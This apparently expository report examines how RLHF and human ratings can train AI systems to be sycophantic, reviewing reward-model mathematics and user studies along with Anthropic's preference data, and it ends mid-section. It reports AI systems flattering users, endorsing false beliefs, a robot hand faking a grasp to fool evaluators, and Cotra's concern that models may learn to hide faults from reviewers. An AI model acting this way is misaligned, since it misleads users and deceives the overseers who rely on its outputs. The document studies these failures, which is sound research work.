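# How Human Review Can Train AI Systems to Be Sycophantic

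## How a reviewer's judgement becomes a training signal

Sycophancy in an AI system is the tendency to win people's approval at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The standard case is a chatbot that agrees with a false belief its user has just expressed. Developers don't intend this, and much of the research on the problem examines how they turn people's opinions of a model's answers into the numbers that train it. People approve of answers for many reasons besides correctness. When they cannot tell whether an answer is correct, they judge it on other qualities, such as whether it agrees with them, reads smoothly or sounds confident.

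The main technique for turning opinions into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a second model that imitates their ratings, score highly. It exists because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by showing a person pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. This took 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

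Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a similar point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. The question of which poem is better has no correct answer in the way that "Who is the president of the United States?" does, so a person's preference stands in for correctness. Where a program can check the result, as it can with much mathematics and code, developers now train on the outcome of that check instead of on preference. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process, and Lambert describes that stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. But plenty of ordinary conversation involves questions that have a right answer that no existing program can check.

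### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is the only human structure that astronauts can see from the Moon. They cannot see it, because the Moon is much too far away. The model drafts two answers. Answer A accepts the premise and explains it by the Wall's length and its route along mountain ridges. Answer B tells the user that the story is a myth. A rater, someone the developer pays to compare or score a model's outputs, picks A because they have believed the story since school.

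The developer keeps the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason for choosing. The record is therefore the same whether the rater picked an answer because it seemed true or because it was pleasant to read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the wider field, describes this format and cautions that such judgements depend on instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for its confidence.

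Thousands of these records go into training a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, as an estimate of how well people would like the answer. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

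The sigmoid turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, the result is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Only the difference counts, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 73 raters in 100 chose A, then A ends up about a point ahead, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

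Raters will not have compared answers to most of the prompts a chatbot later receives, so the reward model has to extrapolate from whatever features of the answers correlated with the raters' choices. From the Great Wall comparison alone, it might learn something about astronauts. From many similar comparisons, it might learn that answers which accept the user's premise score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls this rule an "agreement is good" heuristic.

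The last step trains the chatbot itself, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers put a brake on this, since a reward model is a poor guide to answers very unlike those that raters saw. Shapira and colleagues write the usual objective in this form:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

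KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is large, so the policy stays close to it. When β is large, the reward dominates, along with any bias in it, and Shapira and colleagues prove under what conditions this increases sycophancy. A developer can also apply pressure without training the policy, through best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

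*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the whole sequence to a language model to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test. They wrote sample answers, which were used to teach the model the general style of response, and then ranked the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings supplied the score for the final step. Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, which was more than a hundred times larger. Accuracy also improved. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

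Approval and accuracy rose together in that case, as one would hope when raters can recognise many of the model's mistakes. The difficulty lies with the mistakes they miss. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they did not equate these preferences with human values in general.

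### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters slip all the time, and most of their slips do little harm. Suppose every rater knows that the Great Wall story is false, but three in ten pick answer A anyway, through haste, each independently of the others. With eleven raters the majority still goes wrong about 8 times in 100. With 101 raters it practically never does. The more labels the developer collects, the closer the tally comes to 70 for B and 30 for A, which puts B well ahead. (Developers rarely show one pair to 101 people. The averaging happens inside the reward model, across many comparisons that resemble one another.)

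Suppose that six in ten raters believe the story and therefore pick A. In a sample of 1,000 raters, about 60% pick A, give or take 1.5 percentage points. In a sample of 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.15 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by about 0.4 of a point in both cases, because the extra labels only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold a false belief.

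A blind spot is a kind of error that a reviewer, or a whole group of reviewers, systematically fails to notice or penalise. Combining many reviewers' labels corrects for a blind spot that only one of them has, much as it corrects for a slip, but no number of labels will correct for one that most of them share.

Reward modelling handles random error well. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that using the Bradley-Terry formula amounts to assuming random noise in annotators' choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer one comparison in ten at random, however obvious the better clip. Both assumptions suppose that errors favour neither side overall. If an error always favours the same side, the fitting procedure cannot distinguish it from a preference.

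Agreement among raters is also a weak safeguard. Ouyang and colleagues brought in new labellers who had supplied none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers did. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely adapted to the quirks of the original 40 people, but the new labellers may have had the same blind spots.

A simulated robot hand provided an early, literal example of training on a blind spot. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI post that announced the backflip results, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which made it look as though it had a grip. This behaviour can arise without any intention to deceive. The hand probably happened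 to line up with the object in some clips, people preferred those clips, the reward model gave similar images high scores, and the policy produced more of them.

The evaluators were not careless. In a flat picture with few cues to depth, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it, so more evaluators would have made the same mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

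Christiano and colleagues' paper reports a different kind of failure. In one test, they gathered all their comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and played the same rally over and over. The labels contained no reviewer error, because they came from a program with access to the true score, but they did not cover the situations the policy later reached. Fresh comparisons during training help with such a gap, but they would not have helped with the robot hand, because people would have watched the new clips through the same camera.

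### From the robot hand to sycophancy

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, applied this worry to systems far more capable than the people who review them. In her analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. The child can choose the candidate whose plan makes the most sense to them, but that plan may well ruin the company. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help; some are Schemers, who have their own agendas; and some are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra suggests that a sycophantic financial adviser model might put its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look so good. She also doubted that later correction would fix the problem, because penalising the fault once reviewers discover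 it might teach the model either to behave better or to hide the fault better.

The essay concerns deep learning in general and argues by thought experiment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested on chatbots the hypothesis that flaws in human preferences drive sycophancy. They credit the hypothesis to the essay and to work by Ethan Perez and others. They also adopted a broad definition of sycophancy, under which a model is sycophantic when it "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". That covers a chatbot that gives a poem warmer feedback once the user claims to have written it, even though no fact is at stake.

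Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. They exclude mistakes that the model would have made from ignorance even if the prompt had conveyed no belief to agree with. Narrow sycophancy is easier to count because whether a belief is false doesn't depend on who holds it. The mathematics of amplification uses this sense, as do experiments that compare responses endorsing a false belief with responses correcting it. The broad sense fits cases such as the 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew after the model began to flatter its users. Below, "sycophancy" has the broad sense unless qualified.

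### Four reviewers and what they can see

In Cotra's story, one child does all the judging, but real models face several kinds of reviewer. In this report, a reviewer is anyone whose judgement of an output helps to train, select, release or accept it. What reviewers miss varies because they don't all see the same things.

Paid raters judge other people's conversations. Most of the prompts in InstructGPT's training came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors who ranked the answers had to guess what those customers wanted. Raters follow written instructions and see competing answers together, which makes differences easy to spot, but they never learn whether the advice worked. They also have no stake in the user's belief, and the flattery is not aimed at them, so they will favour agreement mainly when they happen to share the belief or think going along with the customer is good service.

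Users who rate answers in their own conversations, usually with a thumbs up or down, are in nearly the opposite position. They know what they wanted, but they mostly see a single answer, with no other to compare it with. They often asked because they did not know the answer, so it is hard for them to catch a mistake. They are also rating answers that may endorse or correct their own beliefs. In the cases that follow, "user feedback" means ratings of this kind.

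A tester tries a nearly finished model before the developer decides whether to release it. Testers see a wide range of behaviour and can notice things that no single comparison would reveal, such as a tone that starts to grate by the twentieth conversation. However, they cannot see how months of use affect people, and their unease is hard to weigh against good scores.

Professionals also check a model's work before using it, as when a programmer reads generated code or a lawyer reads a draft. They know the subject and can often run the code or look up the case, but they are short of time and tend to skip whatever looks fine. Their verdicts may never enter a training set. They still help select which tools stay in use, because employers keep paying for tools whose output passes the check.

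### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Averaging reviewers' judgements cancels most of the errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that reviewers share. Psychologists have documented habits of judgement that push many people in the same direction, and two of them matter here.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and remember what fits a belief one already holds. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the experiments, Nickerson (1998) stresses that the process is largely unwitting. Unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose, people with this bias believe they are weighing the evidence.

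In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set conformed. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up by two, and tried sets that fitted it, like 8, 10, 12. Each yes encouraged them but was nearly worthless as evidence, because sets that go up by two also increase. Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. They had tried eight sets on average, many of which broke their own hypotheses. The 22 students whose first announced rule was wrong had tried fewer than four on average.

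Norman Wetherick objected in 1962 that a student who proposes a set that fits one hypothesis may be trying to rule out another, so the choice alone does not show that the student is trying to confirm the first. Nickerson discusses this objection at length. It is a fair point about motive, but for a reviewer the outcome matters more. Someone who checks an answer only where they expect it to be right will conclude that it is right.

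Nickerson also distinguishes motivated bias, which defends a belief the person cares about, from unmotivated bias, like that of Wason's students, who had no stake in their guesses about even numbers. A user whose own opinion is at issue can show both kinds, and a paid rater with no stake in the conversation can still show the unmotivated kind. The review also reports that when Jonathan Baron asked people to judge the quality of arguments, many rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones, which would put an answer that admits doubt at a disadvantage.

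The other habit is that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to take in, a quality called processing fluency. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out clearly, such as red, and others in colours that did not, such as yellow. The students judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance and the harder-to-read ones true at chance level. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. In another experiment, people found aphorisms more believable when they rhymed.

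Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that fluency is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true, so relying on it can be reasonable. Language models weaken the cue even when this condition holds, because they write false answers as clearly as true ones. Clear prose is then not diagnostic, in Nickerson's terms, because a reader would expect it whether or not the answer was correct, and training on approval rewards it in both cases.

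The link between ease of reading and belief can also change. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which the easily read statements in a training phase were all false, and participants afterwards judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. Reviewers might similarly learn to distrust polish. But judging trivia about cities is very different from a rater's work, and only experiments with AI systems' own answers can establish how strongly trusting or distrusting polish affects raters' judgements.

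## People judging answers that agree with them

Several groups of researchers have shown people answers from AI systems and measured what affects their judgements. None of these researchers trained a model on those judgements, so the results indicate what a set of ratings would contain, but not how much of it a model would learn.

People may approve of a chatbot's answer because it agrees with what they already believe, is easy to read, or sounds confident. If all of these qualities vary at once, nobody can tell which one made the difference. Tasks where the AI answers with a single number are good for studying the effect of agreement alone, because a number has no tone or prose style.

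### When the AI repeats an expert's mistake

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests need a minimum level of tumour DNA, so if a pathologist overestimates a sample that falls below it, the test may give a false negative. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates differ widely.

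Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, gave this task to 28 people who work with such samples. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the tumour percentage in 20 images without help. Two weeks later they saw the same images again with an estimate from a real AI model. The model did very well on about half of the images but made serious errors on many of the others.

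Rosbach and colleagues were interested in cases where the expert and the AI had made the same kind of mistake, which they call false confirmation. Suppose 30% of the cells are tumour cells, the pathologist first estimates 45%, and the AI estimates 50%. The AI seems to confirm the pathologist's judgement, but both estimates are far too high.

They used a regression to estimate how much weight the experts gave to each number. In cases of false confirmation, where the AI's number was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate, the AI's number had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's first estimate had 0.25. When the AI's number was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident in their answers when the AI's number was close to their own, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it was not.

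Rosbach and colleagues conclude that AI advice can trigger confirmation bias in experts. The results point in that direction, but the evidence is weak. The two weights for the AI's number differ by 0.17, which is about one standard error, so the gap could easily be due to chance. When two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which one a final answer follows. The two groups of cases also differ in other ways. The researchers filtered the 78 close cases for errors in the same direction, but not the 139 distant ones. As for confidence, experts and AI probably agree more often on easier images, where the experts would have felt more confident anyway.

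Half of the images came with a ten-second timer. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the bias, as it had in some studies of criminal investigators and legal judgements. Instead, the experts relied more on the AI in general, and their acceptance of its estimate was less strongly linked to how close it was to their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry defer to the machine whether or not it agrees with them, a habit known as automation bias. That seems plausible, but the weaker link may be a result of the greater reliance, because someone who moves further towards the AI's number on every image will also show a weaker link.

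Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rikard Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them changed a wrong decision once the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The professionals weren't necessarily being unreasonable. A matching second opinion is good evidence if the two advisers make independent mistakes, though very weak evidence if they tend to make the same ones.

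### Answers that take the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister usually has a personal stake in the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied questions of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this without agreeing with any claim the user makes. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters the user.

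Cheng and colleagues first compared advice from 11 models, tested in 2025, with advice from people. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the writer. One writer had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish bags hanging on a branch. The human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from a park without bins, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

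In the study's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure could be a relative increase or a gap in percentage points, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a news report on the study, uses both readings. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The models therefore endorsed 58% of actions if the increase is relative, or 87% if it is in percentage points.

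The paper's chart shows that the increases are in percentage points. Each model's bar is labelled with its difference from the 39% human baseline, and the differences range from 38 to 55, with an average of 48. The Reddit results also support this reading, because the researchers selected posts for which the human rate was zero, and no relative increase on zero can produce the models' 51%. On the general questions, the models therefore endorsed users' actions, on average, more than twice as often as the human advisers did.

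The 87% figure, however, covers only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the typical model were fewer than 900 of the 3,027. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues also gives explicit endorsements as a share of all answers. By that measure, most models still endorsed the action more often than the human advisers did, but two did so less often.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how people react to such answers. In the first two, about 1,600 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a single reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse.

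Participants rated the supportive answers higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to consult it again. These differences are modest, but they are all in the same direction, so averaging over more ratings would not remove them.

The effect on people's view of themselves was larger. Those who received support rated themselves about two points more in the right in the first experiment and one point more in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the supportive one.

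Agreement seems to have made participants surer that they were in the right, with tone contributing little. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in this belief when they rewrote the replies in a warmer, more human style. Participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but those replies swayed them just as much as ones they believed a person had written.

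These experiments have two limits that matter for training. The live conversations concerned ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows which participants really were in the wrong, and a preference for support there is not always a preference for a false answer. The other limit is the lack of a neutral condition. Participants met a model that approved of them or one that condemned them, and the gap in ratings may owe as much to dislike of the second as to fondness for the first. (The researchers explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.)

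In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version received no special instructions, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They first tested how well each version kept to a correct answer when a user repeatedly argued for a different one. The objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

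Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. They did not rate the sycophantic versions any better than the ordinary one. This suggests that people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, although the ordinary model was already fairly agreeable, matching the user's view 72% of the time in a benchmark of opinions about language research.

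With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate differences between the ordinary and sycophantic versions. Participants also had little chance to benefit from the objective version's accuracy. The policy questions had no correct answer, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. Much ordinary user feedback comes from conversations like these, in which users notice the downside of disagreement immediately but can't easily see its benefit.

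### Do people notice that an agreeable chatbot is biased?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political conversations with chatbots in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to a summary in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy, rated the chatbot's answers as better, and were keener to use it again. The same summary reports that people in such experiments trust agreeable models more and see them as less biased, so reviewers may not recognise agreement as a bias they should allow for.

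Cheng and colleagues' evidence on this last point is more limited. In their written comments, participants were about as likely to describe the supportive version of the AI as objective or unbiased (7% of comments) as the critical one (8%). Participants who thought the AI was more objective were also more easily persuaded that they had been in the right.

Partiality goes unnoticed because a person rating a single conversation sees only how the model responds to one side. A user who describes a quarrel with their sister, for example, doesn't see what the model would have told her. Researchers can test for partiality by giving a model the same conflict from both sides, as Naveed and Fain did in one of their benchmarks, and counting how often it tells both people that they did nothing wrong.

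### How true examples can hide a rule

An agreeable answer can mislead even when everything in it is true. Batista and Griffiths showed this with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. A chatbot chose the further sets of numbers, so participants could not go wrong by picking poor tests, as many of Wason's students had.

The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Every participant started from 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely the guess was to be correct. A participant might guess "even numbers going up by two". In the confirming condition, the researchers had told the chatbot to offer a set that fits both the guess and the true rule, such as 8, 10, 12. This set seems to support the guess, but it can't rule out the possibility that any three even numbers would do. In the disconfirming condition, the chatbot offered a set such as 2, 8, 14, which shows that the guess is wrong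 because it fits the true rule but goes up by six.

The confirming example would mislead a perfectly logical person too. For simplicity, suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and every set that obeys a rule is equally likely to come up. There are 125,000 ordered sets of three even numbers (50 × 50 × 50), but only 48 in which the numbers go up by two. The chance of seeing 8, 10, 12 is 1 in 48 if the guess is right and 1 in 125,000 if the true rule is "all even". By Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, this one example multiplies the odds in favour of the guess by about 2,600.

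That would be sound reasoning if the example had come at random from all the sets that obey the true rule. In fact the chatbot chose it to fit the guess, and the participant doesn't know this. Batista and Griffiths put the point in general terms. Write h for a hypothesis, h* for the one the user states, d₀ for what the user knew at the start and d₁ for the new example. The user updates in the normal way:

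p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased source draws d₁ from the true process, and over many rounds the user's belief moves towards the truth. A sycophantic source draws d₁ from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if the user were right. If people's guesses are spread in proportion to how plausible each hypothesis seemed at the start, then on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

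The group as a whole learns nothing, because the examples only reflect what its members already believed. If 20% of people favoured the true rule after the first set, about 20% will favour it later, but each person will be more certain of their first guess. These imaginary users weigh the evidence correctly and are wrong only about where it came from, so the argument does not depend on confirmation bias.

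The researchers tested this with 557 people, who went through three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Besides the two conditions above, one group saw random sets of even numbers unrelated to their guesses, and another used a chatbot that had no instructions about which sets to offer.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Share who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
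|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People clearly grew surer when the examples fitted their guesses, including those who never found the rule. The difference in discovery rates between examples that fitted the guess and examples that broke it could be due to chance. People found the rule much more often with random examples than with the chatbot's default behaviour, but even with random examples about seven in ten failed to find it. Most of them justifiably became less sure of their guesses. However, 16% of the random-examples group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, so the size of the fall in confidence is somewhat uncertain.

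In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of people found the rule. With roughly a hundred people in each group, this differs from the default result by only about six people, so the experiment cannot precisely separate the effect of praise from that of selective examples. It also does not establish why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths mention training on human ratings as one possible cause, but the chatbot may also have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

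Such answers are hard to review because the misleading examples contained no errors. The set 8, 10, 12, for instance, does obey the rule. A rater who checked each message for accuracy would have approved all of them, and would have found the fault only by asking which examples were missing.

### Confident wording and easy reading

Confidence can mislead a reviewer who has no opinion on the subject. Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined this among annotators, whose job is much like that of the raters in RLHF. They generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked annotators to mark the errors in each answer and give it an overall score. The errors annotators marked depended partly on how assertively the answer was worded, and they preferred the more assertive answers.

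For example, two answers might give the same wrong year for the opening of a bridge, one stating it flatly and the other adding "I think" and "around". Both need checking, but the hedges draw attention to the second. A rater who is short of time may look up only the hedged date, and so record an error in only one of the two answers.

A common remedy for poor preference data is to ask raters for specific faults instead of a general impression. If tone influences which faults they notice, a detailed form will carry some of the same bias as a single score. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall scores reflected many types of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, and fluent, assured mistakes may now be rarer but harder to catch. The researchers also offered preliminary evidence that training on such scores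 makes models more assertive, but a training experiment is needed to confirm this.

Ease of reading has received the least attention of the three. Hosking and colleagues' answers varied in complexity, which comes closest to a test of it, but a complex answer may also contain more claims, and so more possible errors. Cheng and colleagues' warm and machine-like replies differed in friendliness, which is separate from ease of reading. The best evidence on fluency is still the work on trivia statements and aphorisms, where the effects were small. Raters probably favour smooth prose, but no study in this group has measured how often it makes them miss an error.

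### When flattery costs trust

Some experiments have found that people trust a sycophantic model less. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked two groups to answer factual questions with an AI's help. One group used a version of GPT built to be sycophantic, and the other used standard ChatGPT. After a first set of questions, participants could choose whether to keep using the model. Those with the sycophantic version trusted it less than the other group trusted standard ChatGPT, as shown by both their choices and their own reports.

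Carro's results probably differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because of what participants could check. Carro's questions had correct answers that participants could verify, so they could catch a model that went along with mistakes. People can't look up the answer to a question like whether they were right to leave their sister off a guest list. If this explanation is correct, reviewers should approve of sycophancy less when they can find the answer, but continue to approve of it when they can't, which is also when developers rely most on human judgement.

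Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that the effect of agreement on trust also depends on the chatbot's manner. In their experiment with 224 people, a chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its opinions to the participant's or did not. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot was neutral, because people took it as sincere. When the chatbot also paid compliments, agreement looked like an attempt to please, which made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. Compliments themselves had some appeal, because they made the chatbot seem more like a social presence.

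People do resist obvious flattery, but ratings with this pattern would not remove sycophancy from a model. Reviewers would give low ratings to answers that agree effusively and high ratings to answers that agree in a neutral tone. Training on those ratings could plausibly produce a model that no longer compliments users but still agrees with them, which is harder for later reviewers to spot.

Some users do notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of ChatGPT and finds serious concern in about 9.5% of them, including concern that ChatGPT validates harmful thoughts or encourages people to withdraw from their friends. The figure is a share of discussions by people who chose to post, so it is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would recognise sycophancy in their own conversations.

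In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and argue that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it, even though the concept is about people. This criticism is now too strong for the field as a whole, given the experiments above, most of which appeared later, but it still applies to many of the figures people cite. For instance, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the answers behind their endorsement rates on advice questions, although they checked a sample against human judgements.

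Naveed and Fain's results strengthen the objection. Their most sycophantic version abandoned nearly all of its correct answers under pressure, while the ordinary model kept most of its correct answers, yet participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. A benchmark can therefore detect a large change in a model's behaviour that users do not report. Users may also object to a tone that no benchmark measures.

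The objection also applies to paid raters, who appear in very little of this research. Most of the participants judged one answer at a time, in a single session, about their own opinions or work. A paid rater compares two answers to a stranger's question and isn't defending a view of their own. Raters' recorded choices, such as those in Anthropic's preference data, can show more directly whether they favour agreement under those conditions.

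## What raters rewarded in Anthropic's preference data

In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues published the first direct test of whether recorded human ratings favour sycophancy. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which had released a large set of its raters' choices, so they could test data that had helped to train real assistants. The assistants they studied (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) have long been superseded.

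Sharma and colleagues first tested whether five AI assistants were sycophantic. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it, and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 did so least often, on 42%. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, which could explain the sycophancy. But the assistants had much else in common, so the researchers examined the ratings directly.

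### Who made the choices

The ratings came from a dataset called HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. For the helpfulness half, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with tasks such as answering questions or editing documents. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it better.

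Unlike most paid raters, these crowdworkers wrote the questions themselves, so an answer could agree or disagree with something they had just typed. They probably had less at stake than a user with a real problem, since many would have been inventing tasks for the job.

### What predicted a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues had to infer the raters' reasons from their choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. It judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, more assertive, better written or funnier, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

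P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is GPT-4's verdict on a feature and α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference in reward split into separate qualities. The regression was Bayesian, which means it used the data to revise a starting assumption about the weights. That assumption was that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

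The regression correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the 1,000 pairs that the researchers had set aside. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, was correct about 72% of the time. The 23 labels were therefore enough to predict these raters' choices almost as well as a much larger model did.

No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% (a weight of 0.24). But these effects add up, so an answer ahead on three features of that strength would win about 67% of the time.

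Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. To test how stable this result was, Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then repeated it with individual features hidden. Agreement stayed near the top throughout, but in some versions an authoritative tone predicted choices better. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, but agreeing with them could improve an answer's chances even when GPT-4 rated it no more truthful than the alternative.

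There are two reasons to be careful with the agreement result. The smaller one is that it combines two labels, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs they only implied, because the regression could not reliably separate the labels' effects. Agreement's high rank therefore comes from comparing the sum of two effects with single effects.

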